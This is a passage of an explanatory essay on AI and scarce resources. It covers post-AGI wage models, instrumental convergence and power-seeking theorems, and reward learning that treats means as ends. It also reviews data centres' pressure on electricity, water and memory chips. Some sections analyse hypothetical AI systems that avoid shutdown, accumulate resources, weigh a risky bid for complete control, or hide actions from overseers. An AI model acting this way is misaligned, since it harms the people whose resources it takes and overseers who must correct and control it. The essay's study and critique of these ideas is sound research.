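Cutting the labour share from 60 to 40 per cent raises the wage a little, and cutting it much further lowers it. Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries is still above the level that maximises wages, so more automation should raise wages there. They attribute 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. These estimates are encouraging about the near future, but the table shows why they can't settle what happens as the share approaches zero. The wage eventually collapses if capital per worker stays fixed, but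 may not if capital grows fast enough. With capital per worker (k) at 100 and a labour share of 5 per cent, the wage is 3.97, well above any wage in the table.

In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages also rise for a while and then collapse before machines can do every task. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that wages rise and labour's share falls in the range that fits current data. In the extreme case where AI is a perfect substitute for workers, both fall.

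### When machines can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. He also assumes that computing power grows without limit. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, commend him for defining AGI in economic terms, since this makes it possible to reason rigorously about its effects.

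He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, perhaps live performance or hospitality, doesn't. In the long run machines take part in all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. In the simplest case, where everything is a bottleneck, output settles at

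output = A × (compute + human work measured in compute)

A is the output that one unit of compute produces, and each person's work is measured by the compute needed to replace it. A worker earns what that compute would cost. Suppose replacing all human work would take 100 units of compute and A is 1.

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Wages as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
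| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The share of output that goes to wages shrinks exactly as fast as output grows, so total wages stay the same. In the real economy, that share could fall very far. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains perform at most about 10²⁸. He cites an estimate of 10⁵⁴ for the compute that might one day exist.

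Workers still do at least as well in total as they did before AGI. His proof of this is short:

1. In a competitive economy, no rearrangement of workers and machines can raise total output.
2. Move a small, representative fraction n of the workers into a zone without AI, where they produce as people did before. They make n times the old total wage.
3. The rest of the economy loses what those workers were contributing, which is n times the new total wage.
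4. Since the move can't raise output, the new total wage must be at least as high as the old one.

This is a claim about the total, so particular groups can lose. Restrepo distinguishes two paths. If compute is scarce, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and automation is limited by the discovery of new methods, a trade can lose its work as soon as somebody discovers how to automate it. Wages jump up and down on this path, and workers suffer a sudden loss when the last of their tasks is automated. Total wages can drop from a peak without falling below their level before AGI.

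The model also doesn't determine who gets the other 99 per cent. In the last row of the table, a tax of 10 per cent on compute income would raise 990, almost ten times the total wages. Without such a tax, people who own no compute would live on the same 100 for ever, even if human beings as a group owned everything. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land. So whether growth leaves most people with more is a political question, which depends on whether the owners of compute will share or whether anyone can make them.

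*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys this literature and concludes that forecasts of output after AGI depend heavily on their assumptions. In the studies it covers, wages rise, stagnate or collapse, and growth explodes or runs into bottlenecks. It adds that a goal expressed only as consumption, utility or survival leaves out much of what makes a life good. A person with a generous income could still live in a world with no wild fish, or have no say in how that world is run.

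### Where the guarantee on wages breaks down

Restrepo notes that his proof assumes compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land or energy, the zone without AI has to compete for them with the rest of the economy.

Suppose ten villagers grow food worth 10 units on a rented field, pay 4 in rent and keep 6 as wages. If a data centre or a solar farm offers 20 for the field, the villagers can't match it, because their whole harvest is worth only 10. They would have to find other work or another field. If they owned the field instead, they could rent it out for 20 and buy food, as long as somebody still grew it and its price hadn't risen as much as the rent.

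Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that combined wages and returns to land would still rise, so people as a group would not be worse off even without any income from compute. But this again protects landowners and not tenants, who have only wages. The argument also holds only if the bidder obeys property law.

How much growth leaves for other users depends on how far the bidding for resources goes. Data centres already compete with other users for electricity, and physical limits on energy and matter would eventually cap any economy's growth. Other users are most at risk from a bidder who always wants more.

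## Checking whether the optimiser's demand for resources stops

An optimiser's demand for a resource stops when more of it would not raise the optimiser's score. The hospital's rota program reached that point at 900 staff hours, because it had 90 theatre slots to fill and no way of adding any. Whether another optimiser has a stopping point depends on what it could do with one more unit of money, energy or staff time. If the extra unit can't raise its score, it has no reason to take the unit, and the remaining resources are available for other values. If an extra unit always raises the score a little, slack and growth only postpone the conflict with other values.

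### Why almost any goal calls for resources

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) gives a well-known argument that demand for resources normally has no stopping point. He argues that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm, because certain kinds of behaviour help with nearly every goal. These behaviours, which he calls "drives", include self-protection, protecting the system's goals from modification, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Designers need not build these drives in, because a system that plans well will get further towards most ends with more energy and more computers, so its plans will tend to include getting them.

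The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists time, space, matter and free energy among the resources that serve almost any goal, because a system can turn them into hardware, backups and protection. Gathering resources for their general usefulness is called instrumental resource acquisition.

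In an early illustration, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the whole Earth into computers to search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Its goal has nothing to do with people or their land. The machine competes with them only because it can convert what they live on into computing power.

### A model with regions and resources

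Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) formalise this reasoning in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In their mathematical model, the world consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides a pool of resources among the regions, and the resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use up resources, produce new ones or turn one kind into another, so machines and techniques count as resources too. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows a feasible plan with the highest total score.

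Suppose people live in one region, a valley, and the agent is indifferent to it, meaning that its score is the same whatever happens there. By their Theorem 2, the agent will take resources from the valley anyway if three conditions hold:

1. Some plan for the valley pays for itself. It may need resources at the start, as building solar panels does, but it returns them and yields more.
2. The agent can spare those starting resources from its plans elsewhere.
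3. With the extra resources, it can reach a higher score in the other regions than the best it could reach without them.

Let u be the best score the agent can get elsewhere without the valley's resources. A plan that takes nothing from the valley scores at most u elsewhere, plus a constant for the valley. The plan that takes the resources scores more than u elsewhere, plus the same constant, so no plan that takes nothing can be the best one.

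The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes *something*, and gathering a few fallen branches would satisfy it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world, the Bit Universe, to show how much an agent can take. Each region is a row of cells that each hold a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It earns a point for every 1 outside the valley and nothing for anything inside it.

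Suppose the valley and three other regions have ten cells each, and the other regions hold only 0s. Without burning the valley, the agent can turn at most 15 of the 30 cells outside it into 1s, by burning the remaining 15. If it burns the whole valley first, it can turn 20 of them into 1s. In general, when the other regions start with at least as many 0s as the valley has cells, every optimal plan burns all of the valley's cells or all but one.

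The outcome is different if the agent can run out of things to do. Suppose the other regions start with 26 ones and four zeros. The agent burns four cells in the valley to complete the other regions. Burning any of the remaining six would gain it nothing, but it has no reason to spare them either.

An agent that cares about the valley may still ruin it for the people there. If the agent earns points for the valley's 1s, it ends with at most one 0 in the valley, because it burns or overwrites the 0s. Residents who liked their own pattern lose it. Theorem 3 covers agents that care a little about the valley. If events there can change the agent's score by at most three points, and using the valley's resources elsewhere would add ten, the agent takes the resources.

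The theorems give the agent no reason to touch the valley if taking its resources would use up more than it yields, if the extra resources would improve nothing elsewhere, or if the agent loses enough by disturbing it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the first case is implausible for the Earth. Whether they are right depends on how much the agent would lose by leaving the Earth's sunlight and matter unused. The second case arises when the agent can fully achieve its goal with enough resources.

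Some critics reply that trade and cooperation also help with almost any goal, so a capable system would have reason to treat people well. The agent in the model does trade, but only while trade brings in more resources than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the incentive to trade could protect people as long as the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

They also concede that their agent is unrealistic. It finds the best of all feasible plans, which no real system can do, and it stands outside the world it acts on. Other agents appear only as parts of regions whose behaviour it can predict. The result of every action is certain, so trying to seize resources never risks failure.

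### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares start from one agent with a particular score. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what most possible scores would lead an agent to do. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which pays a reward, and it follows an optimal policy, the rule for choosing moves that earns the most over time. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measure it like this:

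power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V − R)

V is the most reward the agent can get from that state onwards, and R is the reward for being in that state, which the agent can no longer influence. The average is over many possible ways of assigning rewards. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values reward at the next step relative to reward now.

If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that one state's reward. Two states that the agent can stay in or move between have a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two random draws. With n such states, the power is n/(n + 1), so it is 0.91 for ten states and 0.99 for a hundred. Adding states always increases the agent's power, but the ninety added after the first ten increase it by less in total than the second one does.

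The main results come from counting. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of four states, one of which is being switched off, and the states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Of the 24 ways to assign those rewards, six give being switched off the highest reward, and in the other 18 the agent gets more reward by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved that, for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, at least half of the ways of shuffling any set of rewards favour avoiding shutdown in environments like this one. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised that bound to three-quarters for the example in the earlier paper. They add that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

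These proofs cover only optimal policies in finite environments. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. The step from staying switched on to gathering resources is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues suspect that optimal policies which give the far future almost as much weight as the present tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents". But they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes it away from others.

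The theorems therefore don't settle whether demand stops. They show that keeping options open serves most goals, but an agent can sometimes do that with few resources. For example, a robot may need only a charger and a locked door to avoid being switched off.

### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many agents would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity for good. The argument for AI catastrophe needs the third claim. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

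He has three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems for that purpose. The first is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown. An agent that resists shutdown is dangerous if it already has a harmful goal, but this doesn't show that it would have one. An agent that wants to save whales would also seek a better position from which to save them.

His next objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which a designer replaces the off switch with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland contains enough states, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders who accept this must also accept that building a Dreamland is an easy way to make AI safe. They could reply that a sensible agent would treat the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then they can no longer infer what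 the agent will do by counting states, which is how they derived its resistance to shutdown.

Finally, Thorstad objects that we learn little about the agent we have by shuffling its rewards. We can write down the values of a man who would rather rob an old lady than help her across the road, but that doesn't make it likely that Thorstad could have grown up with them. The LessWrong post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* also describes the theorems as a regularity across different goals. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

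The Dreamland objection works against arguments that count states, because the count depends on how the modeller divides up the world. It doesn't affect the valley, where Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare two plans under a single fixed score. Thorstad mentions a longer version of his paper that also argues against their model. The bank example applies to both kinds of argument, but its agent is held back by other values, which the agents in the argument from omitted values lack.

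### When power is worth its price

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has asked what an agent with random desires would do. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that such an agent may tend to keep its options open, but that this doesn't amount to a tendency to disempower people. Getting rid of people could close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also objects that the thesis is true but uninteresting if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends at no cost.

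Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a modest version of the thesis against both critics. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes and of odds between them. He proves that if one of two positions allows everything the other does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the wider one. If the range is wider in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Money, energy and computing power may widen the range in roughly this way, though he says treating them so involves "quite a bit of idealization".

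In reply to the charge of triviality, he argues that such an agent will also give things up to gain power. How much it will give up depends on how satisfied it already is. Suppose an agent rates outcomes from 0 to 1 and can count on a rating of u if it does nothing. A bid for complete control fails with probability p, and gives the agent a rating of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The bid has the higher expected rating when 1 − p is greater than u. An agent whose present prospects rate 0.2 should therefore accept any risk of failure below 80 per cent, while one whose prospects rate 0.95 should accept only risks below 5 per cent.

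Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of every random agent. Say there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other nine become equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 25 per cent, and the others get about 8 per cent each. The value of each position depends on how easy the agent is to please:

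| Agent | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless | 1 | 0.92 |
| Finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless | 0.11 | 0.25 |

He concludes that the thesis is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. It is much less predictive in a world of many strong parties, where grabbing power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet life. He does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

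One person's power, in his sense, doesn't always reduce someone else's. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Material resources are different, because two parties can't burn the same litre of fuel. An agent that wants enough fuel can leave people short of it, even if it wants no control over anybody.

### Goals that resources can finish

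A satiable goal is one that a finite amount of resources fully meets, after which more adds nothing. An open-ended goal has no such amount. The wording of an objective can move it from one kind to the other, as these versions of the hospital program's objective show:

| Objective | Where its demand for resources stops |
|---|---|
| Fill this week's 90 theatre slots | At 900 staff hours |
| Do as many operations as possible by Sunday | At whatever it can get hold of and use by Sunday |
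| Do as many operations as possible in this building, every week | When nothing from outside can speed up the work inside |
| Do as many operations as possible, anywhere, for ever | Nowhere |
| Make it as certain as possible that the 90 slots are filled | Nowhere, though each extra unit adds less |

Deadlines and boundaries limit an optimiser's demand for resources less than they seem to. A deadline protects only the resources that the optimiser can't reach and use in time, so it protects fewer resources from a faster optimiser. Restricting a goal to one place limits where the results must appear, but the optimiser can still take resources from elsewhere. In Minsky's example, a machine built to find a proof that might fit in a notebook uses up a planet in the search.

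A finite goal can also take a lot of resources if it has to be reached quickly. Thorstad quotes an example from Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives everyone alive several tumours, because testing on everybody is the fastest way to find a cure. If the people had asked for a cure by a set date, a smaller trial might have been enough.

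Many objectives combine several goals. Once the optimiser has met the satiable ones, all further resources go to the open-ended one, even if its weight is tiny. Suppose an agent gets 99 per cent of its possible score from one small factory and the last 1 per cent from all the other matter it can reach. It has a use for all of that matter but, by the rule for risky bids, should accept less than a 1 per cent risk of losing everything to get it. A mostly satisfied agent is therefore fairly safe for people who can resist it, but much less safe for people who can't.

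An open-ended goal can also override a value that the objective does include. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for agents that can value some achievable amount of their goal enough to outweigh the harm of disempowering people. Suppose an agent loses 1,000 points if it harms people and gains one point for each tonne of steel. It would harm people to gain 5,000 tonnes, but not to gain 500. If steel can earn it at most 100 points in total, it won't harm people for any amount of steel.

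### How doubt extends a finite goal

The earlier example of a system that has to make 15 widgets showed that even a satiable goal can call for spare capacity. The amount depends on how the objective treats uncertainty. Suppose a program has to keep a hospital powered during a blackout, and each backup generator works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

| Generators | Chance that at least one works | Gain from the last one, in percentage points |
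|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90 |
| 2 | 99% | 9 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.09 |

The hospital needs only one working generator, so the goal can be fully met. But if the program's score is the chance that at least one generator works, every extra generator raises the score a little. The gains soon become too small to matter to anyone at the hospital, but they never reach zero, so a program that gives no weight to other uses of the money has no reason to stop buying generators.

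A designer could deduct half a percentage point from the score for every generator. The program would then buy three, since the fourth adds only 0.09 points. This works only if the deduction reflects what other people lose. If it covers the generators but not the noise they make at night, the patients' sleep is still an omitted value.

The designer could instead set a target of 99 per cent, which two generators meet. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that the fuel supply will fail and stop all the generators at once, no number of generators can bring the chance of success above 95 per cent. The program then has to store fuel or take control of the supply to reach its target. A modest target can therefore require a lot of resources if the world is unreliable enough.

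A target also leaves open which plan the program uses. Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that agents could accept any plan that meets a threshold instead of searching for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that a reliable way to meet a threshold is to build a second, more powerful system that pursues the goal without restraint. Setting a target doesn't prevent this, so the designer also has to limit how the program can reach the target.

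### How training can turn means into ends

So far we have assumed that the designer chooses the objective, but developers often train AI systems on objectives learned from people's choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how such a system can come to pursue something for its own sake when people value it only as a means. In the paper's opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it but want to stay healthy. If she dislikes it, an assistant that assumes she likes vegetables will keep cooking them when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

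Their formal example has three states, which we can illustrate with a charity. The charity waits for a site where it can build a clinic, and each week there is a 1 per cent chance that one comes up. It then spends a week raising money, which everybody hates and which scores −1. The next week it opens the clinic, which scores 20, and then it goes back to waiting. This cycle takes 102 weeks on average and scores 19 points, or about 0.19 a week. The charity could instead keep raising money every week and never build.

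Suppose the learned objective gives a week of fundraising +1 instead of −1, a small error next to the 20 points for a clinic. The full cycle then earns 21 points in 102 weeks, or about 0.21 a week, while endless fundraising earns 1 a week. A system that maximises this objective raises money for ever and never opens a clinic. It scores −1 a week by the true measure, the worst result possible in this example.

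Marklund and colleagues then explain how such an error can arise. In a common training method, people see two short sequences of events and pick the one they prefer. The algorithm fits rewards to these choices as if people judged only what happens within each sequence, but people also consider what each sequence will lead to. For example, someone comparing a charity that has just raised money with one still waiting for it will prefer the first, because the money will pay for a clinic.

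They prove that if the sequences are a single step long, the choices link all the states and there is unlimited data, the learned reward for a state equals its long-term value to the person plus a constant, so it includes everything the state is useful for. In the three-state example, a system trained this way stays at the intermediate step forever if the final goal is worth slightly more than 1. With longer sequences, the learned reward is a mixture of true reward and long-term value, and in this example even a small share of long-term value can cause the failure.

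The danger is greatest in environments where the states people care about recur only rarely and the system can remain in useful but unrewarding states. Holding money, land or computing power is one such useful state, since an owner can go on holding them indefinitely. A system that learned to value these resources for their own sake would have no stopping point, even if the people who trained it wanted only one clinic.

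Marklund and colleagues prove the result about small errors only for their three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of the error to be too strict for real systems. They think the problem is likely to occur more widely, but leave a general theorem to later work.

### Evidence from trained agents

Some small agents have already pursued means as if they were ends. Thorstad describes one that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. In settings with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. A key is useless without a chest to open, so the number of chests should have limited its demand for keys. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It chopped them as fast as it could, and in new settings it destroyed the forest.

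Marklund and colleagues mention a 2018 experiment in which agents played Atari games using reward functions learned from people. Those functions tended to reward steps towards a result as well as the result itself, which is the first half of the problem in the charity story.

Thorstad doubts that we can conclude much from such cases, because many of the agents were very simple. A system trained on a vast amount of text understands why it would be a mistake to hoard keys. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, whether it would collect keys and leave the chests shut. It said it would not, and it also refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer.

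This is reasonable evidence that language models understand instructions better than the key-collecting agent did. But it is weak evidence about what a system will do after training has rewarded it for gathering something, since knowing that a reward is misguided doesn't remove the incentive to earn it. A few answers to hypothetical questions also don't measure how a system behaves over a long task with access to real money or computers.

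To measure demand directly, a tester needs a task with a known resource requirement and a supply that exceeds it. Suppose a job takes two hours of computing time and the agent may claim up to a hundred. An agent that claims two or three hours has a stopping point for this task. If it claims all hundred, it may be insuring against failure or collecting computing time for its own sake. Repeating the test with a guarantee that the job will finish in two hours would help to distinguish these motives, since the extra time would then have no value as insurance. The same design works for money or for access to accounts and files. The count would be unreliable if the agent hid its actions from its overseers.

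## Electricity, water and memory chips used by AI today

AI companies already compete with other people for scarce inputs, and public records show some of the results. The optimisers here are firms that want more capable models and more revenue, both of which require data centres full of chips. A firm's objective includes its own electricity costs, but not the bills of households on the same grid, the water in the local river, the air around a power plant or the price of other people's laptops.

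Each of these omitted values shares an input with data centres, so the first test is easy to apply. The other three are harder because they depend on how much spare capacity a place has, how fast it can add more, and whether the firms will ever have enough.

### Whether the demand is levelling off

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than in 2024, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an April 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Data centres built for AI increased their use by 50 per cent. The IEA expected all data centres together to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 per cent of world electricity demand. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA's November projection was 1,000 TWh, with AI responsible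 for about three-quarters of the increase.

The total has grown even though AI has become much more efficient. The IEA finds that the energy used per task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary web search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video, or running a model that reasons at length or acts as an agent, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text reply. So far, the firms have wanted more computing power even as each task has used less energy, and these figures don't suggest that they are close to having enough.

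A lack of money could stop the companies first. Data-centre investment now exceeds what they can fund themselves, so its pace depends on lenders and shareholders who expect a return. But a firm that runs out of credit still has an open-ended goal, and it will start buying again as soon as investors are willing to fund it.

### What a price rise measures

Electricity comes from regional grids, so a world figure of 3 per cent is a poor guide to a household's bill. The clearest price record comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 American states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, DC. PJM holds capacity auctions, in which it pays the owners of power plants to be ready to run during a future year, and these payments later reach household bills. The auction price is low when there are plenty of plants and jumps when PJM can barely find enough.

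The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*, an October 2026 newsletter article, lists the prices in the second column below. The third column is a calculation for a household that draws 3 kilowatts when the grid is busiest and pays the full auction price.

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt per day | Cost to the household per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.64 |
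| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $24.63 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (the cap) | $30.04 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (the cap) | $30.43 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (the cap) | $29.66 |

New Jersey's utility board said in June 2025 that capacity prices were the main cause of monthly bill increases of $22.67 to $28.02, close to the $22 increase between the first two rows. Actual bills vary because many suppliers fixed their prices in advance.

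Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's markets, estimated in November 2026 that forecast data-centre demand had added $29.4 billion to capacity costs over the last four of these years. Phillips reports in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs* that this is 46 per cent of the total. According to Maryland's consumer advocate, PJM's board accepts that data centres are a root cause of the shortage and disputes only the remedy.

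The estimate measures what the auctions would have cost without the forecast data-centre demand. When supply is tight, removing any large group of users lowers the price for everyone else, so the figure doesn't show that data centres are a less responsible use of power than steelworks or air conditioning. Consumer advocates also argue that some of the forecast demand may never appear, in which case households have been paying for a shortage that hasn't happened.

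Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put most of the blame on PJM. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in PJM's version cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy data and access to the rebuilt model. The two explanations are compatible, because a small error in the amount PJM buys moves the price much more when supply is tight.

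Some bill increases have neither of these causes. Pennsylvania's average residential bill rose from $106.03 in 2020 to $166.73 in 2025, but capacity prices didn't jump until June 2025, so most of that rise must have another cause.

The auctions in the last three rows of the table all cleared at a price cap that federal regulators had approved, so their prices don't measure how scarce capacity was. PJM estimated by simulation that the 2028/29 price would have been $554.72 without the cap. The shortage appeared instead in the quantity PJM bought, which was 6,831 megawatts (MW) less than its reliability standard requires. That left a reserve of 14.4 per cent against a target of 20 per cent. PJM says that this means more risk, not that it will be unable to supply its customers.

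### When a new customer lowers everyone's bill

The IEA has found no consistent link between data-centre growth and higher electricity prices, according to TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*. A grid has large fixed costs, which a new customer can either help pay or increase. Suppose a region spends $500 million a year on plants and lines and sells 10 TWh, and a new data centre would use another 2 TWh a year.

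| What happens | Yearly fixed cost | Sales | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | $500 million | 10 TWh | 5.0 cents |
| Data centre runs on spare capacity | $500 million | 12 TWh | 4.2 cents |
| Data centre needs new plants and lines | $700 million | 12 TWh | 5.8 cents |
| The same, but half the demand arrives | $700 million | 11 TWh | 6.4 cents |

In the second row the data centre uses spare capacity, and every other customer gains. In the third row the other customers lose, because the additions cost more per unit than the old system did. If the additions had cost $100 million instead of $200 million, the average would have stayed at 5 cents. The other customers would also pay 5 cents if the data centre paid for all the additions itself, whatever they cost.

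The IEA compares steady demand to an airline route that always fills its seats, which lets the airline charge less per ticket. Data centres can provide such demand, but they often ask for larger connections than they need at first and add servers over time. The last row shows the risk in this, as the grid company has built for 2 TWh and other customers share the cost of the unused capacity.

Even a strained grid has spare capacity for most of the year, because companies build enough plants to meet demand in the few busiest hours. A data centre that cuts its consumption in those hours can run on capacity that would otherwise be idle. The IEA recommends that grid operators offer faster connections to data centres that agree to do this. It also estimates that data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts (GW) of batteries by 2030, mainly to smooth sudden swings in the power AI servers draw. It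 says these batteries could support the grid if their owners had a reason to share them.

### The wait for new supply

A high price is supposed to attract builders, whose new plants then bring it down. In PJM the price rose more than ninefold in one auction, yet three auctions later new plants and upgrades provided only 525 MW, about a thirteenth of the shortfall. The 525 MW figure comes from Phillips's *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*.

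Data centres go up faster than the equipment that supplies their electricity. The IEA follows 93 large AI sites by satellite, and TechRadar reports that their capacity rose from under 2 GW to about 17 GW in two years. Renewable power projects take one to five years, and transmission lines take three to five times longer. Gas plants also face a wait, because turbine orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025.

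The price cap adds to the delay because it offers less to anyone thinking of building a plant. It also saved customers money, keeping the cost of the July auction at $16.4 billion instead of the $29.7 billion in PJM's simulation. In Howland (2026), *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop".

PJM now plans a one-time purchase of about 6.8 GW of new supply, on contracts of up to 15 years. The plants must be running by June 2032, but the 6,831 MW shortfall begins in June 2028, so households in the region could pay high prices for a less reliable grid for up to four years. Even if the new plants later make power cheaper, a family that moves away in 2031 would have paid the high prices without getting the benefit.

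### Air and water near the site

Some American developers avoid the wait by building gas plants next to their data centres. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of this on-site capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States, though only about a fifth of the projects it tracks had started clearing land or building by April 2026. These plants reduce demand in the capacity auction, but their turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog, closer to the data centres' neighbours. The harm depends on the filters, the wind and how many people live nearby.

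The IEA calculates that a developer supplying reliable power without the grid must install 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than it uses, so a 100 MW data centre needs 130 to 170 MW of turbines. If 15 to 27 GW of turbines ran all year and emitted 0.45 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a mid-range figure for gas plants, the total would be roughly 60 to 106 million tonnes a year. The true amount would be lower, since some of the turbines are spares.

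The IEA projects that emissions from all data centres will reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2 per cent of the electricity sector's total. Its November outlook projects that they will rise by 70 per cent by 2030. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that gas is expected to supply about 60 per cent of the electricity in American AI data centres, coal about half in China, and renewables nearly 70 per cent in the European Union.

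Data centres' electricity is less clean than their contracts suggest. Renewables account for nearly half of the electricity in their purchase agreements, but coal and gas generate about 60 per cent of what they use. A company that counts its contracts can report a cleaner mix without changing what nearby power plants burn.

AI may also save energy elsewhere. The IEA estimates that known uses, such as running factories more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if companies adopt them widely. By comparison, 1,000 TWh of data-centre electricity is 3.6 exajoules. Adoption has been slow so far, and the savings wouldn't go to the people who live beside the turbines.

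Water use is harder to judge from a distance, because rain in one river basin doesn't ease a shortage in another. Suppose a river supplies 100 units a day in spring and 60 in August, and the town and farms along it use 55. A data centre that takes 8 units does no harm for most of the year but leaves the basin 3 units short in August. Its yearly total wouldn't show this shortage. The operator may be able to switch to a cooling system that uses less water, but such systems usually draw more electricity from the grid.

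Applying these tests to water therefore requires figures for each site and season, which Texas has had trouble getting. Developers there failed to answer the state's surveys of water use, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). The governor has told the state's water agency to penalise them. Until they answer, officials can't say which basins have water to spare.

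### Memory chips for everyone else

Advanced AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. The companies that make it also make ordinary memory for phones, laptops and cars. In April 2026 the IEA wrote that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory had developed over the previous six months and would probably last at least until the end of 2027. In November it still listed memory among the bottlenecks it expected to persist for years.

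Other buyers risk higher prices to the extent that manufacturers can switch production from ordinary memory to memory for AI. Suppose factories process 100 silicon wafers a week, 20 for AI and 80 for everything else. If AI orders double and no new factory opens, 60 wafers remain for other buyers, and the price of ordinary memory has to rise until they want a quarter less. If a $600 laptop contains $50 of memory, doubling the memory price adds about 8 per cent to the price of the laptop. A well-off buyer will hardly notice the increase, but a school in a poor country might. The AI company will pay much more for memory than either, because a late shipment can leave an expensive data centre idle.

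The memory market is global, so the effect extends beyond places that host data centres. People with high electricity bills can complain to a regulator, but laptop buyers have no regulator to complain to and have to wait for new factories.

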